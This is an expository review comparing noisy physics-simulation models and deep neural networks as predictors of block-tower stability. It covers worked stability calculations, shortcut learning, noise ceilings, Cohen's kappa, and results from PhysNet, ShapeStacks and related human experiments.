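# Simulation models and deep networks as predictors of physical scenes: stability illusions, human-like errors and generalisation to new scenes

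## Two ways to predict what a stack of blocks will do

Intuitive physics is the everyday ability to anticipate how objects will fall, roll, slide and collide. People do this quickly and without lessons in mechanics, but they also make regular mistakes. Psychologists have long tried to explain both the skill and the mistakes. Computer scientists took up the problem because they wanted machines that could predict physical events from an image or a video. Both groups have relied heavily on block towers, because anyone can say at a glance whether a stack looks likely to fall, and the correct answer can be calculated with elementary mechanics.

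*A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2016) compared two kinds of program that predict from pictures whether a tower of blocks will fall or stand. One such tower could have four cubes, each 1 m wide, stacked one per level, with the second cube 20 cm to the right of the first, the third 10 cm to the left of the second, and the fourth 25 cm to the right of the third.

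One way is to estimate the position of each cube and pass the positions to a physics engine, the kind of software that moves objects in video games. The engine applies gravity and contact forces, calculates where every cube will be a hundredth of a second later, and repeats this step for two seconds of simulated time. If the top cube's height has then changed by more than 20 cm, the prediction is "falls". If the positions and physics are exact, the result is the ground truth, the outcome that the real forces would produce. To imitate people, researchers add small random errors, run the simulation several times and pool the outcomes. They call this model an intuitive physics engine.

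The other way is to predict the outcome directly from the picture, without first estimating the blocks' positions. A deep network passes the picture's brightness values through many layers of weighted sums and simple functions, and the last layer gives a probability that the tower falls. The weights are arbitrary at first. During training, a program feeds in a picture with a known outcome, calculates a penalty for the network's answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. A common choice of penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct outcome. The penalty is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and about 2.30 if it was 0.1. Zhang and colleagues trained convolutional networks, which apply the same learned filters at every position in an image, on up to 200,000 labelled pictures.

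A simulation needs no labelled towers, but someone has to build the physics into it, and its predictions depend on a good estimate of where the blocks are. Some critics also doubt that a brain could run that much computation. A trained network answers in a single pass, but only the question it was trained for. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a network that has learned to label towers "falls" or "stands" has no clear way to give the direction of the fall unless its training included labels for direction. A simulation gives the direction along with the rest of the outcome.

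Either kind of model can be judged by whether its predictions are correct, whether it makes the same errors as people, on the same towers and in the same direction, and whether it generalises to scenes unlike those used to train or adjust it. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. An exact simulation given the blocks' true positions is always right, for any number of blocks, and so makes none of the human mistakes. A network could learn to reproduce human answers for four-block towers, including the mistakes, and then fail on five-block towers.

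### When a tower stands

Checking whether a model's prediction is right requires the exact rule for stability. The centre of mass of a group of blocks is the average position of their mass, which for equal cubes is the average of their centres. *ShapeStacks* (Groth, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) gives the condition for a single column of blocks at rest on level ground. At every level, the centre of mass of all the blocks above must lie over the supporting block. Strictly, it must lie over the area where the two touch, but for equal cubes checked at every level this is equivalent. If the condition fails at any level, the tower falls.

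For example, in a tower of three cubes, each 1 m wide, positions can be measured in metres to the right of the bottom cube's centre. A cube can support a load whose centre of mass lies within 0.5 m to either side of the cube's own centre. The tower therefore needs two checks: whether the middle cube can support the top one, and whether the bottom cube can support the other two together.

| Tower | Centre of second cube | Centre of third cube | Third relative to second | Joint centre of upper two | Outcome |
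|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight lean | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | stands |
| Strong lean | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | falls |
| Counterweight | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.40 | stands |
| Near the limit | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | stands |

In the tower with the strong lean, each cube is offset 0.40 m from the one beneath, and either neighbouring pair would stand by itself. But the upper two cubes together have their centre of mass at 0.60 m, which is 10 cm beyond the edge of the bottom cube, so they tip off as one piece. Checking each cube only against its neighbour would wrongly predict that the tower stands.

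It also gives the wrong answer for the counterweight tower, this time predicting a fall when the tower stands. The second cube's centre is 10 cm past the edge, so it would fall alone, but the third cube brings their joint centre back to 0.40 m. Groth and colleagues note that nobody could build such a tower from the bottom up, one object at a time.

The last row shows a balanced tower, which stands but has blocks that overhang so far that a small shift would topple it. If an observer overestimates each of the two offsets by 4 cm, the estimated centres become 0.34 and 0.68, their average is 0.51, and the observer predicts a fall. People often see balanced towers as about to fall, even when the whole stack is visible. A persistent, systematic error like this is called a physics illusion.

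The four-cube tower from the beginning passes all three checks, so it stands. Its centres lie at 0, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.35 m. The top cube's centre is 0.25 m from the third's. The centres of the top two cubes average 0.225 m, almost exactly over the centre of the second, and those of the upper three average about 0.22 m, well inside the edge of the first.

The rule can also be used to check simulators. Groth and colleagues compared it with their physics engine's output for every stack they generated and discarded the stacks on which the two disagreed, because the disagreement came from the engine's imprecision.

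### Training scenes and new scenes

Researchers who train a network usually divide their labelled pictures at random. The training program uses one part, the training set, to adjust the network's weights. The researchers use another part, the test set, to measure accuracy on pictures that played no role in training. This guards against a network that has merely memorised its examples, but against little else, because both sets come from the same source and share its regularities.

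The mix of outcomes also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that if they placed their blocks uniformly at random, about 75% of the towers would fall, so a program that always answered "falls" would score about 75%. They instead drew the positions from a narrower distribution, so that half of the towers stood.

Other regularities are harder to spot. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers removed the link between shape and location, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned location. Nothing in the training set had favoured shape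 over location as the basis for an answer. (Counting white pixels would have worked too, as the moons were smaller.)

Location was a shortcut, a visual cue that predicts the right answer in the training scenes but not in general. The pictures that exposed it were an out-of-distribution test, meaning that they differed in a known way from the training scenes. In another example, a network recognises cows on grass but not on a beach.

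Towers that spread further sideways fall more often, so a network could also use the width of the outline as a shortcut. Width alone doesn't determine whether a tower falls, though. The counterweight tower in the table is 1.60 m wide and stands, but with both upper cubes at 0.55 m it would be only 1.55 m wide and would fall. A network that relied on width could still score well on randomly generated three-cube towers, because an ordinary test set would contain few cases where the shortcut fails. Changing the number of blocks is a better test, because the relation between width and stability is different for a stack of three than for a stack of six.

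Simulation models have a similar problem. Researchers fit their few adjustable numbers, such as the typical size of the error in a block's position, to human answers, and numbers that suit one kind of scene may not suit another. Wang, Jedoui and colleagues, in *Probabilistic simulation supports generalizable intuitive physics*, dealt with this by fitting a simulator to six of seven kinds of scene and testing it on the one left out, repeating this for each kind.

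Larger models and datasets have not eliminated shortcuts. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 multiple-choice tests of video understanding. On 35 of them, models given no video frames came within five percentage points of the accuracy of a strong model that had the video. They could reach that accuracy using the answer options, question wording and similar questions elsewhere in the test. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to pair two nearly identical videos that share a question but have opposite answers, and to give credit only for getting both right. A model that relies on anything the two videos have in common will give the same answer twice and earn no credit. Passing such a test is good evidence that a model did not rely on the shortcuts the test removes, but it does not rule out other shortcuts.

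### Likeness to human answers

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model works as people do. Two judges who are each right about 80 towers out of 100 may be wrong about the same 20 or about a different 20 each. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a video model was 73.2% accurate at predicting whether two objects would touch, compared with 74.2% for people, but its answer differed from the human majority's on 26.4% of the scenes. A model can also differ from people by being right about scenes that they often get wrong.

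Researchers most commonly use correlation to measure how closely a model's predictions match people's. For each tower, they compare the share of people who answered "falls" with the model's figure, which may be the share of simulations that ended in a fall or the probability from a network. The correlation across all the towers is 1 if the two sets of numbers rise together along a straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Correlation ignores constant differences. If 90%, 60% and 20% of people expect three towers to fall, and a model gives 75%, 45% and 5%, the correlation is exactly 1, even though the model and most people disagree about the middle tower.

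People also disagree with one another, so no model can match their answers perfectly. The noise ceiling is the best fit any model could reach given that disagreement. To estimate it, researchers usually split the participants randomly into two halves, average each half's answers for every scene, and correlate the two sets of averages. *3D Shape Perception Integrates Intuitive Physics and Analysis-by-Synthesis* (2023) repeats this over 1,000 random splits and notes that the result probably underestimates the true ceiling, because averages from half the participants are noisier than averages from the full group.

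The standard correction takes the correlation between the halves, r, and estimates the reliability of the full group's averages as 2r/(1 + r). The highest correlation a model could reach with those averages is the square root of that reliability. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses this method for human ratings of images. With r = 0.80, the reliability is about 0.89 and the ceiling about 0.94, so a reader who took r for the ceiling would wrongly conclude that a model correlating with people at 0.80 had reached it. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, note a related confusion in brain research, where people often treat split-half reliability as the maximum correlation. It is instead a limit on the share of variance a model can explain, which is the square of a correlation.

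Correlation works on graded answers. For single verdicts, researchers use Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) applies kappa to right/wrong scores, counting two judges as agreeing on an item if both are right or both are wrong. For two judges who are each right 80% of the time, kappa depends on how often their errors coincide. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they match on 68% by chance, and kappa is 0. If they match on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. If their errors never coincide, they match on only 60%, and kappa is −0.25.

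Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, found that when two judges are equally accurate, kappa is the share of scores that one would have to copy from the other, with the rest independent, to produce the observed agreement. A kappa of 0.69 is therefore equivalent to one judge copying the other's scores on 69% of the items. Even a kappa of 1 would not prove that the two use the same method. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that work differently but always return the same list.

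Kappa is hard to interpret when the judges' accuracies differ. If one judge is right 95% of the time and another 65% of the time, they can both be right or both be wrong on at most 70% of items. Chance alone would produce about 64%, so their kappa cannot exceed roughly 0.18, however similar the items they find difficult. Kappa is 0 if only one judge is perfect and undefined if both are. It is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval still spanned about 0.2 with 400 trials.

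Kappa also depends on which data go into the formula. Li and colleagues calculate it from the yes/no answers rather than from right/wrong scores. For a yes/no question, the observed agreement is the same either way, but the agreement expected by chance differs. If each judge says "yes" half the time, chance agreement on the answers is 50%. The two independent judges with 80% accuracy match on 68% of items, so they get a kappa of 0.36 from the answers, entirely because both are usually right, and 0 from the right/wrong scores.

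## The 2013 model of tower judgments as noisy simulation

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed the intuitive physics engine and tested it on five tasks. The psychologist Kenneth Craik had already suggested the general idea that the brain builds working models of the world and runs them, much as engineers test a bridge design before building it. Several later models combined Newton's laws with noisy observation, but they covered only one or two simple objects, such as two colliding points whose relative masses people had to judge. Battaglia and colleagues wanted a single model that could answer different questions about piles of many blocks.

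### From a scene to an answer

The model answers a question about a tower in four steps:

1. It draws a starting scene, by taking the true positions of the blocks and shifting each one by a small random amount.
2. It runs a physics engine on this scene, sometimes adding a small push.
3. It repeats both steps many times, with new random shifts each time.
4. It pools the outcomes with a rule that fits the question.

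Three numbers control the randomness and the physics. Sigma (σ) is the typical size of the error in a block's position, and represents an observer's uncertainty about where the blocks are. Phi (φ) is the size of the unseen forces an observer might allow for, such as a breeze or a bump. Mu (μ) is the ratio between the masses of heavy and light blocks, and equals 1 if all the blocks are alike. When σ and φ are zero, there is no noise and the model gives the ground truth.

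An earlier paper by the same three researchers has more detail on the procedure. In the version that Hamrick, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Internal physics models guide probabilistic judgments about object dynamics*, describe, each block's two horizontal coordinates receive independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The shifted blocks may now overlap, which solid objects can't do, so the program moves them apart. The engine then runs for two seconds of simulated time, and a block counts as fallen if it has moved more than 10 cm. With N simulations, the model's answer is an average:

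answer = [f(start 1, end 1) + … + f(start N, end N)] / N

The function f turns one simulation into a number. For the question "Will this tower fall?", Battaglia and colleagues used the proportion of blocks that fell. Suppose that five simulations of a ten-block tower end with 10, 10, 0, 7 and 3 fallen blocks. On average, 6 of the 10 blocks fall, so the answer is 0.6. Counting the simulations in which any block fell would give 0.8 instead. Under the averaging rule, a tower that collapses completely counts as less stable than one that loses a single block from the top.

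For the direction of the fall, the simulations are the same, but f is the angle of the fallen blocks' average final position. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues report in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference* that the 2013 model used 48 simulations for each prediction.

### Sixty towers

In the basic experiment, 13 people looked at 60 towers, each a random stack of ten blocks, and rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the tower would fall. They rated every tower six times, in separate rounds, and after each answer they saw how gravity affected the tower.

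The 2011 experiment followed much the same procedure with ten people. The blocks measured 20 × 20 × 60 cm, and the camera travelled halfway round the tower so that viewers saw every side before a screen hid it. The program that built the towers placed each block where the blocks beneath could support it, though adding later blocks could still make the tower fall. Viewers therefore could not identify unstable towers by looking for a block with nothing under it.

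In 2013, the noisy model's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.94), while predictions from exact physics had a correlation of only 0.64 (0.46 to 0.79). People found the task hard, and 66% of their answers were correct when the researchers converted the ratings into stand-or-fall verdicts. Accuracy was also 66% in the 2011 experiment, where 33 of the 60 towers stood, so always answering "stands" would have scored 55%.

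The comparison between 0.92 and 0.64 somewhat favours the noisy model, because Battaglia and colleagues chose σ and φ to fit these same ratings, while the exact physics model had no parameters to adjust. But neighbouring values of σ and φ also gave high correlations, and the chosen values later worked in other tasks.

The researchers found no improvement from feedback over the six rounds. They also tested ten new people without feedback, whose average ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with those of the original group. This is roughly the noise ceiling, and the model's 0.92 is close to it. In 2011, Hamrick and colleagues had found a larger gap. Their model reached 0.89, while the groups with and without feedback again agreed at 0.95. They concluded that people's judgments contained some systematic structure that the model did not capture.

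### Why balanced towers look as if they will fall

One of the 60 towers was balanced, but people rated it among the least stable in the set, and the noisy model also gave it almost no chance of standing. Battaglia and colleagues compare it to stone balancing, in which someone stacks rocks in positions that look impossible. The stones do balance, but almost any slightly different arrangement would collapse. An observer who is unsure of the exact positions and considers several nearby arrangements will therefore mostly imagine collapses.

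Zhang and colleagues point out that the opposite mistake is much less likely, since a little uncertainty rarely makes an unstable tower look stable. For example, a column of four 1 m cubes has three joints and is stable only if the offset at every joint is less than 0.5 m. The offset is the horizontal distance from the supporting cube's centre to the centre of mass of the cubes above it.

Suppose each of the three offsets is 0.4 m. The centres of the upper cubes are then about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.73 m to the right of the bottom cube's centre, and the tower stands with 0.1 m to spare at every joint. Zhang and colleagues gave each cube a position error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. An offset between two cubes includes the errors of both, so its standard deviation is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14 m. The joint seems to fail if the error adds more than 0.1 m to the offset, which is 0.71 standard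 deviations. In a normal distribution this happens 24% of the time.

Each joint therefore seems to hold in 76% of simulations, but all three seem to hold in only 0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76 = 44%. The tower falls in the other 56%, so most simulations give the wrong answer even though each joint on its own is usually simulated correctly.

An unstable tower might have one joint with an offset of 0.6 m and two centred joints. A simulation predicts that it will stand only if the error reduces the 0.6 m offset by more than 0.1 m, which again happens 24% of the time. The centred joints almost never seem to fail, so they have almost no effect on the result, and the other 76% of simulations correctly predict that the tower will fall.

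For a single joint, the two mistakes are equally likely. But a tower stands only if every joint holds, so noise makes a stable tower look unstable more often than it makes an unstable one look stable. Adding joints strengthens this effect. A column of ten cubes with all nine offsets at 0.4 m would seem to stand only about 8% of the time. A four-cube tower with offsets of 0.2 m would seem to fall in only about 5% of simulations, so the illusion is confined to towers near their limit.

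The table repeats the four-cube calculation with different amounts of noise. The last row uses the same position error, relative to block width, that Battaglia and colleagues fitted to their participants.

| Position error per cube (s.d.) | Balanced tower seems to fall | Unstable tower seems to stand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 22% | 8% |
| 0.10 m | 56% | 24% |
| 0.20 m | 74% | 31% |

Multiplying the probabilities treats the joints as independent. This is correct for a single column of equal cubes with independent, normally distributed position errors, because the errors in the centre-of-mass offsets are uncorrelated. It is an approximation for other shapes and arrangements. The standard deviation of 0.14 m is exact only for the top joint. At lower joints it is nearer 0.12 m, because the errors of the cubes above partly cancel out in their combined centre of mass. With that correction, the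 balanced tower with 0.1 m of noise seems to fall 51% of the time instead of 56%.

Unseen forces have a similar effect. A nudge can topple a balanced tower but is very unlikely to make an unstable one stable. Zhang and colleagues later tested directly for this asymmetry in errors in people and trained networks, and found it only in people.

This kind of error matters little in ordinary life. Battaglia and colleagues note that their random towers probably included more borderline cases than people usually see. Most real piles are either clearly stable or clearly about to fall, and for those the noisy model and exact physics would give the same prediction.

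### Height and other visual cues

Battaglia and colleagues tested whether people might judge a tower by its appearance instead of simulating it, for instance by assuming that tall stacks fall. They tried to predict people's ratings from combinations of geometric features, such as the number, positions and heights of the blocks. These combinations predicted the ratings less well than the simulation in every experiment, and sometimes far less well.

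In the 2011 results, height alone predicted people's stability ratings better than exact physics did (correlations of 0.77 and 0.69), though not as well as the noisy model (0.89). The sideways offset of the tower's centre of mass had a correlation of only 0.22. Taller towers tend to be less stable, so height and the simulation's predictions overlap. Hamrick and colleagues therefore calculated how well each predicted the ratings with the other held constant. The correlation was 0.79 for the simulation and 0.52 for height. Height apparently influenced people's ratings more than it influences the noisy simulation's predictions.

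They then removed the height cue by showing nine people 108 towers that were all 1.6 m tall. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.76 for the noisy model and 0.73 for exact physics, which is no real difference given standard errors of about 0.04. This supports the claim that people use some knowledge of physics beyond height, but not the claim that noise is essential. Part of the noisy model's advantage on the original towers may have come from height, because a taller stack of the same ten blocks probably has more levels, and noise makes a tower with more joints look less stable.

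The best cue also changes with the task. Hamrick (2012), in *Physical Reasoning in Complex Scenes is Sensitive to Mass*, used towers that mixed heavy and light blocks. The height of the centre of mass was the best simple predictor of stability ratings, with a correlation of 0.79, while the correlation for tower height fell to 0.64. Neither measure indicates which way a tower will fall. The obvious cue for direction is the side towards which the centre of mass leans, but in 2011 its correlation with people's answers was only 0.18, against 0.66 for the simulation. Someone who relied on cues would need a different one for each question and a way of knowing when to switch, whereas the simulation used the same procedure throughout. This is a better argument for simulation than the fit to any single set of ratings, although it does not rule out that people combine simulation with a height cue.

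### Direction, mass and a bumped table

Battaglia and colleagues' other four experiments changed the question or the scene while keeping as much of the model as possible. In each they compared the full model with a reduced version that ignored something people could see or might be unsure about. The table gives the correlations with people's average answers. (For directions, the researchers used a circular correlation, which treats 359° and 1° as close together.)

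| Task | Full model | Reduced model | Correlation of reduced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of fall | 0.80 | no noise | 0.61 |
| Will it fall? Heavy and light blocks | 0.80 | all masses equal | 0.63 |
| Direction of fall, heavy and light blocks | 0.78 | all masses equal | 0.41 |
| Bumped table, direction of bump unknown | 0.89 | obstacles ignored | 0.68 |
| Bumped table, direction of bump shown | 0.86 | obstacles ignored | 0.64 |
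| Bumped table, direction of bump shown | 0.86 | direction ignored | 0.82 |
| Bumped table, direction of bump shown | 0.86 | both ignored | 0.58 |

Ten people used a mouse to turn a line on the ground until it pointed where they expected the tower to fall. Their average answer was within 45° of the model's for 89% of the towers, compared with 25% for directions picked at random. Battaglia and colleagues kept σ and φ at the values from the first experiment, so the noisy model's lead over exact physics on this task did not come from fitting the noise to people's directions.

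The two experiments with heavy and light blocks used pairs of towers that had the same shape but differed in which blocks were heavy. The heavy blocks had ten times the mass of the light ones, and colour showed which were heavy. Any cue based only on shape gives the same answer for both towers in a pair, so a difference in people's answers must come from the masses. People did answer differently, and the model predicted the differences with a correlation of 0.73 for stability and 0.50 for direction.

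Hamrick describes a closely matching pair of experiments, with ten people in each and 48 shapes for each question. The participants knew that the dark stone blocks were much heavier than the pale plastic ones, but nobody told them the ratio. In the stability experiment, people gave reliably different ratings to the two towers in 23 of the 48 pairs, and the model did so in 21. Fifteen pairs were in both sets, and people and the model agreed on which tower was less stable in 13 of them.

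Neither study establishes what mass ratio people had in mind. Battaglia and colleagues got the best fit with a ratio of 8. Hamrick used somewhat different settings and got the best fit with a ratio of 4. In both cases, the true ratio of 10 fit almost as well.

In the most complicated test, ten people looked at a table holding red and yellow blocks in one or more stacks, and imagined a bump hard enough to knock at least one block to the floor. They rated which colour was more likely to fall off. Battaglia and colleagues combined 12 arrangements of blocks with five tables to make 60 scenes. One table was flat, and the other four had low obstacles along some of their edges, which could stop a sliding block. A blue arrow showed where the bump came from in one condition, while in the other people had to allow for every direction.

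The model simulated bumps of many strengths, from ones that dislodged a few blocks to ones that cleared most of the table. If there was an arrow, the model used only bump directions within 45° of the arrow. Its answer was the proportion of fallen blocks that were red, averaged over the simulations.

Ignoring the obstacles made the fit clearly worse, so people seem to have taken them into account. The evidence that they used the arrow is weaker, because a model that ignored it still reached 0.82, and the difference from 0.86 was not statistically significant. Each scene appeared with two different arrows, which allows a more direct comparison. The change in people's ratings between the two arrows correlated at 0.64 with the change in the model's predictions. When the obstacles were changed instead, with no arrow shown, the correlation was 0.88.

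### How many simulations one judgment takes

A person who glances at a tower for a few seconds is unlikely to run 48 simulations. Battaglia and colleagues estimated the number a person runs from how much people's answers varied. If each answer is the average of a fresh set of random simulations, a person's repeated answers to the same tower will differ, and they will differ less when each set is larger. The variance of an average of k independent simulations is the variance of a single simulation divided by k. For instance, if the standard deviation is 0.4 for single simulations of a tower and 0.2 for a person's repeated answers on the same scale, then k is (0.4/0.2)², or 4.

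People's answers were consistent with roughly three to seven simulations per judgment. A model limited to so few simulations still approximated the full set well. The estimate assumes that all of the variation in people's answers comes from the simulations. If their answers also vary because they press the wrong key or use the rating scale differently from one round to the next, the true number is higher.

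Later work used response times instead. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which people predicted whether a ball would pass through a hole. People took longer when the simulations gave less certain predictions, as they would if they kept simulating until they were confident enough to answer. A model built on this idea estimated an average of two to four simulations per decision. So few simulations would require less computation, which partly resolves the doubt about whether the brain could do it, though other psychologists dispute that people simulate such events at all.

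### What the researchers fitted and what they supplied

Battaglia and colleagues fitted very little of the model to human data, and they did not adjust the engine's laws of motion to match people's mistakes. They fitted σ and φ to the stability ratings in the first experiment. The best σ was 20% of the length of a block's shorter side, which would be 4 cm for the blocks in the 2011 study, and the best φ corresponded to a light tap. They fitted μ to the stability ratings for heavy and light blocks and reused that value for direction. For the bumped table, they kept σ but replaced φ with a range of much larger forces, based on the bumps that participants had seen in practice trials.

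The researchers, however, chose by hand what the simulation should represent and which rule should turn its outcomes into an answer to each question. The rules are natural, but the model does not explain how people find a suitable rule when they hear a new question.

The fitted values also don't show where the noise comes from. Battaglia and colleagues found that uncertainty about positions and uncertainty about forces changed the predictions in similar ways, so a small increase in one could offset a small decrease in the other. Smith and colleagues report that, for a task in which a bouncing ball disappeared from view, researchers needed another kind of noise, which disturbed the ball's path during the simulation and at each collision. *A stochastic world model on gravity for stability inference* puts the noise in the direction of gravity instead.

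The researchers gave the 2013 model the true size and position of every block instead of an image, and used σ to represent all the errors that vision would introduce. The model applied the same σ to every block, although a person is presumably less sure about a block that is partly hidden. Its good fit to human answers is therefore evidence about the physical part of the model, not about how people get from an image to a set of blocks. Zhang and colleagues had to add that stage for their comparison with networks. Before simulating, their program used three pictures of each tower to run a 5,000-step search for block arrangements that would produce matching pictures.

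## Networks that learned stability from images of towers

The 2013 simulation model started from the true positions of the blocks. In 2016 two research groups showed, within days of each other, that a deep network could learn to predict from a picture alone whether a tower would fall. Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016), at Facebook's AI laboratory, wrote *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*. Li, Azimi and colleagues (2016), in *To Fall Or Not To Fall*, doubted that people judge towers by simulating them and asked whether a network could learn the skill without simulation. Both groups used a physics engine only to label the training pictures.

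### Training PhysNet

Lerer and colleagues used a commercial game engine to stack two, three or four coloured blocks in random arrangements and record what happened. They varied the camera position, lighting and background from tower to tower so that the network would not depend on one appearance. They ran 180,000 simulations, with equal numbers of stable and unstable towers, and kept 12,288 for testing.

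Their network, PhysNet, takes one picture of a tower before it moves and predicts both the probability that the tower falls and where the blocks will be after 0, 1, 2 and 4 seconds. For each time, it produces a 56 × 56 map giving the probability of the background and each of the four block colours at every point. The training penalty is the sum of the errors on the maps and the error on the fall. The maps let PhysNet predict which way a tower will fall, but it needed recordings of falling towers to learn this.

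PhysNet correctly predicted the outcome for 89.1% of the rendered test towers. A model that only took a weighted sum of the pixel values scored 52.9%, barely better than guessing.

PhysNet's maps of where the blocks end up are harder to assess. One measure divides the area shared by a block's predicted and actual positions by the total area the two cover. PhysNet averaged 75.4% on it, but a program that assumed nothing would move scored 72.0%, because half of the towers stand. If both were perfect on the standing towers, they would have scored about 51% and 44% on the falling ones. PhysNet's advantage is clearer in the probabilities it gave the correct label at each point, which had a geometric mean of about 0.90. Always predicting each colour's overall frequency would give about 0.61.

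### Photographs of real towers

Lerer and colleagues also tested their networks on real blocks. They painted four wooden cubes red, green, blue and yellow, stacked them by hand in front of a white bedsheet, and filmed them at 60 frames per second. Someone held a white pole against the top block, then lifted the pole quickly so that an unstable stack could fall. They used the pole for stable stacks too, so that its presence would not reveal which stacks were unstable. The set has 493 examples: 115 with two blocks, 139 with three and 239 with four. About half the stacks are stable. Other researchers have since reused the set, including in tests of vision-language models.

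On these photographs PhysNet's accuracy fell to 66.7%, with a standard error of about 2 points. The number of blocks does not explain the drop, because PhysNet correctly judged 94.5% of rendered two-block towers but only 66.1% of photographed ones. It also tended to predict that real towers would stand when they actually fell. Lerer and colleagues had not tried to match the simulated blocks to the real ones, and they suggest that the two behaved differently. Small flaws in the wooden cubes also affected which stacks fell. If the flaws are too small to see, nobody could score 100% from the pictures. The ten people Lerer and colleagues tested did about as well as PhysNet.

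Most of the networks had first been trained to name objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. This pretraining made a large difference on photographs of towers, where one of the networks, GoogLeNet, scored 69.0% with it and 59.2% without. On rendered towers, GoogLeNet scored 86.5% either way.

Li and two of the same colleagues had more trouble with real images when they tried to use a network to guide a block-stacking robot. In *Visual Stability Prediction and Its Application to Manipulation* (Li, Leonardis and Fritz, 2016), a network trained on rendered colour images did no better than guessing on real scenes. They then reduced every image to a silhouette, which removed differences in texture and lighting, and retrained the network. It correctly judged 78.6% of 84 possible placements for a new block. The structures were only one block deep, so a silhouette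 kept most of the information needed to judge stability.

Better training images also helped. Groth and colleagues built the ShapeStacks dataset from 20,000 simulated stacks of two to six objects. About half contain only cubes, and the rest mix cuboids, cylinders and spheres. Their results with Inception-v4, a larger convolutional network, are below, as listed in *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023).

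| Training stacks | Simulated test stacks, all shapes | Photographs of real cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes only | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| Cuboids, cylinders and spheres | 84.9% | 66.3% |

The network trained on cubes beat PhysNet by 8 points on the photographs. It also matched the 75% scored by a program that reconstructed the blocks from the image and ran a physics engine on them. Training on the wider range of shapes didn't help with the photographs, which show only cubes.

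### New numbers of blocks and new shapes

Lerer and colleagues tested whether their networks could judge towers with a number of blocks they had never seen in training. They left either the three-block or the four-block towers out of training and then tested the networks on the missing size.

| Network | Missing size | Accuracy on that size | Accuracy if training included it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysNet | 3 blocks | 84.5% | 87.9% |
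| PhysNet | 4 blocks | 77.3% | 84.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 3 blocks | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 4 blocks | 71.3% | 82.3% |

The networks' accuracy fell less when they were tested on three-block towers after training on both smaller and larger ones than when they were tested on four-block towers after training only on smaller ones. All four results are still well above chance.

Li and colleagues included much taller towers in their 16,000 generated scenes, which had 4, 6, 10 or 14 blocks of equal or varying size, in stacks one or several blocks deep. All the blocks looked like plain wood, which made their edges harder to pick out. A network trained on towers of 4 and 6 blocks correctly judged the stability of 69.9% of those with 10 and 14, while training on the taller towers and testing on the shorter ones gave an accuracy of 86.9%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to networks learning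 richer features from complex towers.

Their other results suggest a simpler explanation, that short towers are easier to judge. A network trained on all the sizes averaged about 76% on tall towers and 94% on short ones. Compared with this network, the one trained only on short towers scored about 6 points lower on tall towers, and the one trained only on tall towers scored about 7 points lower on short ones, so neither direction of transfer was clearly better.

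The 77.7% figure for ShapeStacks also needs care, because 53% of the pictures in that test show stacks made only of cubes, the one shape the network was trained on. If the network was right about 90% of those, for example, it was right about only 64% of the rest. Groth and colleagues were surprised that it did so well on other shapes, and suggested that it had learned something about centres of mass.

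Results were less favourable in a building task, in which Groth and colleagues had a program stack objects one at a time in positions that a network predicted would be stable. With the network trained on varied shapes, some towers of cubes or cuboids reached 12 objects, twice the height of the tallest training towers. The network trained on cubes did reasonably well with cubes but mostly failed with other shapes.

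### Agreement with people

PhysNet was more accurate on rendered towers than the best of the ten people in Lerer and colleagues' experiment. Its confidence that a tower would fall correlated with the share of people who expected it to fall, at 0.69 for one kind of image and 0.45 for the other. People's answers correlated slightly less with the true outcomes, at 0.60 and 0.41. Lerer and colleagues concluded that the network's predictions closely match human judgment.

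The comparison gives the network an advantage, however, because its confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, while a true outcome can only be 0 or 1. Suppose that 95%, 60%, 40% and 5% of people expect four towers to fall, and only the first two do. The majority is right about every tower, but the percentages have a correlation of only 0.84 with the outcomes. A network whose confidence matched the percentages would have a correlation of 1 with them. A network can therefore correlate with people's judgements more closely than the true outcomes do without making any of people's mistakes.

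In *Humans and convolutional neural networks prioritize similar visual features in intuitive physics* (2025), Calabro, Bainbridge and colleagues asked 500 people to judge the stability of five-block ShapeStacks towers and trained an Inception-v4 network on the true outcomes of other towers. People's verdicts matched the network's on 81% of the towers and the true outcomes on 68%. The network's accuracy averaged about 75% on separate test towers. If it was equally accurate on the towers people judged, then people and the network were both wrong about 19% of them, compared with the 8% expected if their errors were independent. Cohen's kappa between their right/wrong scores would then be about 0.54.

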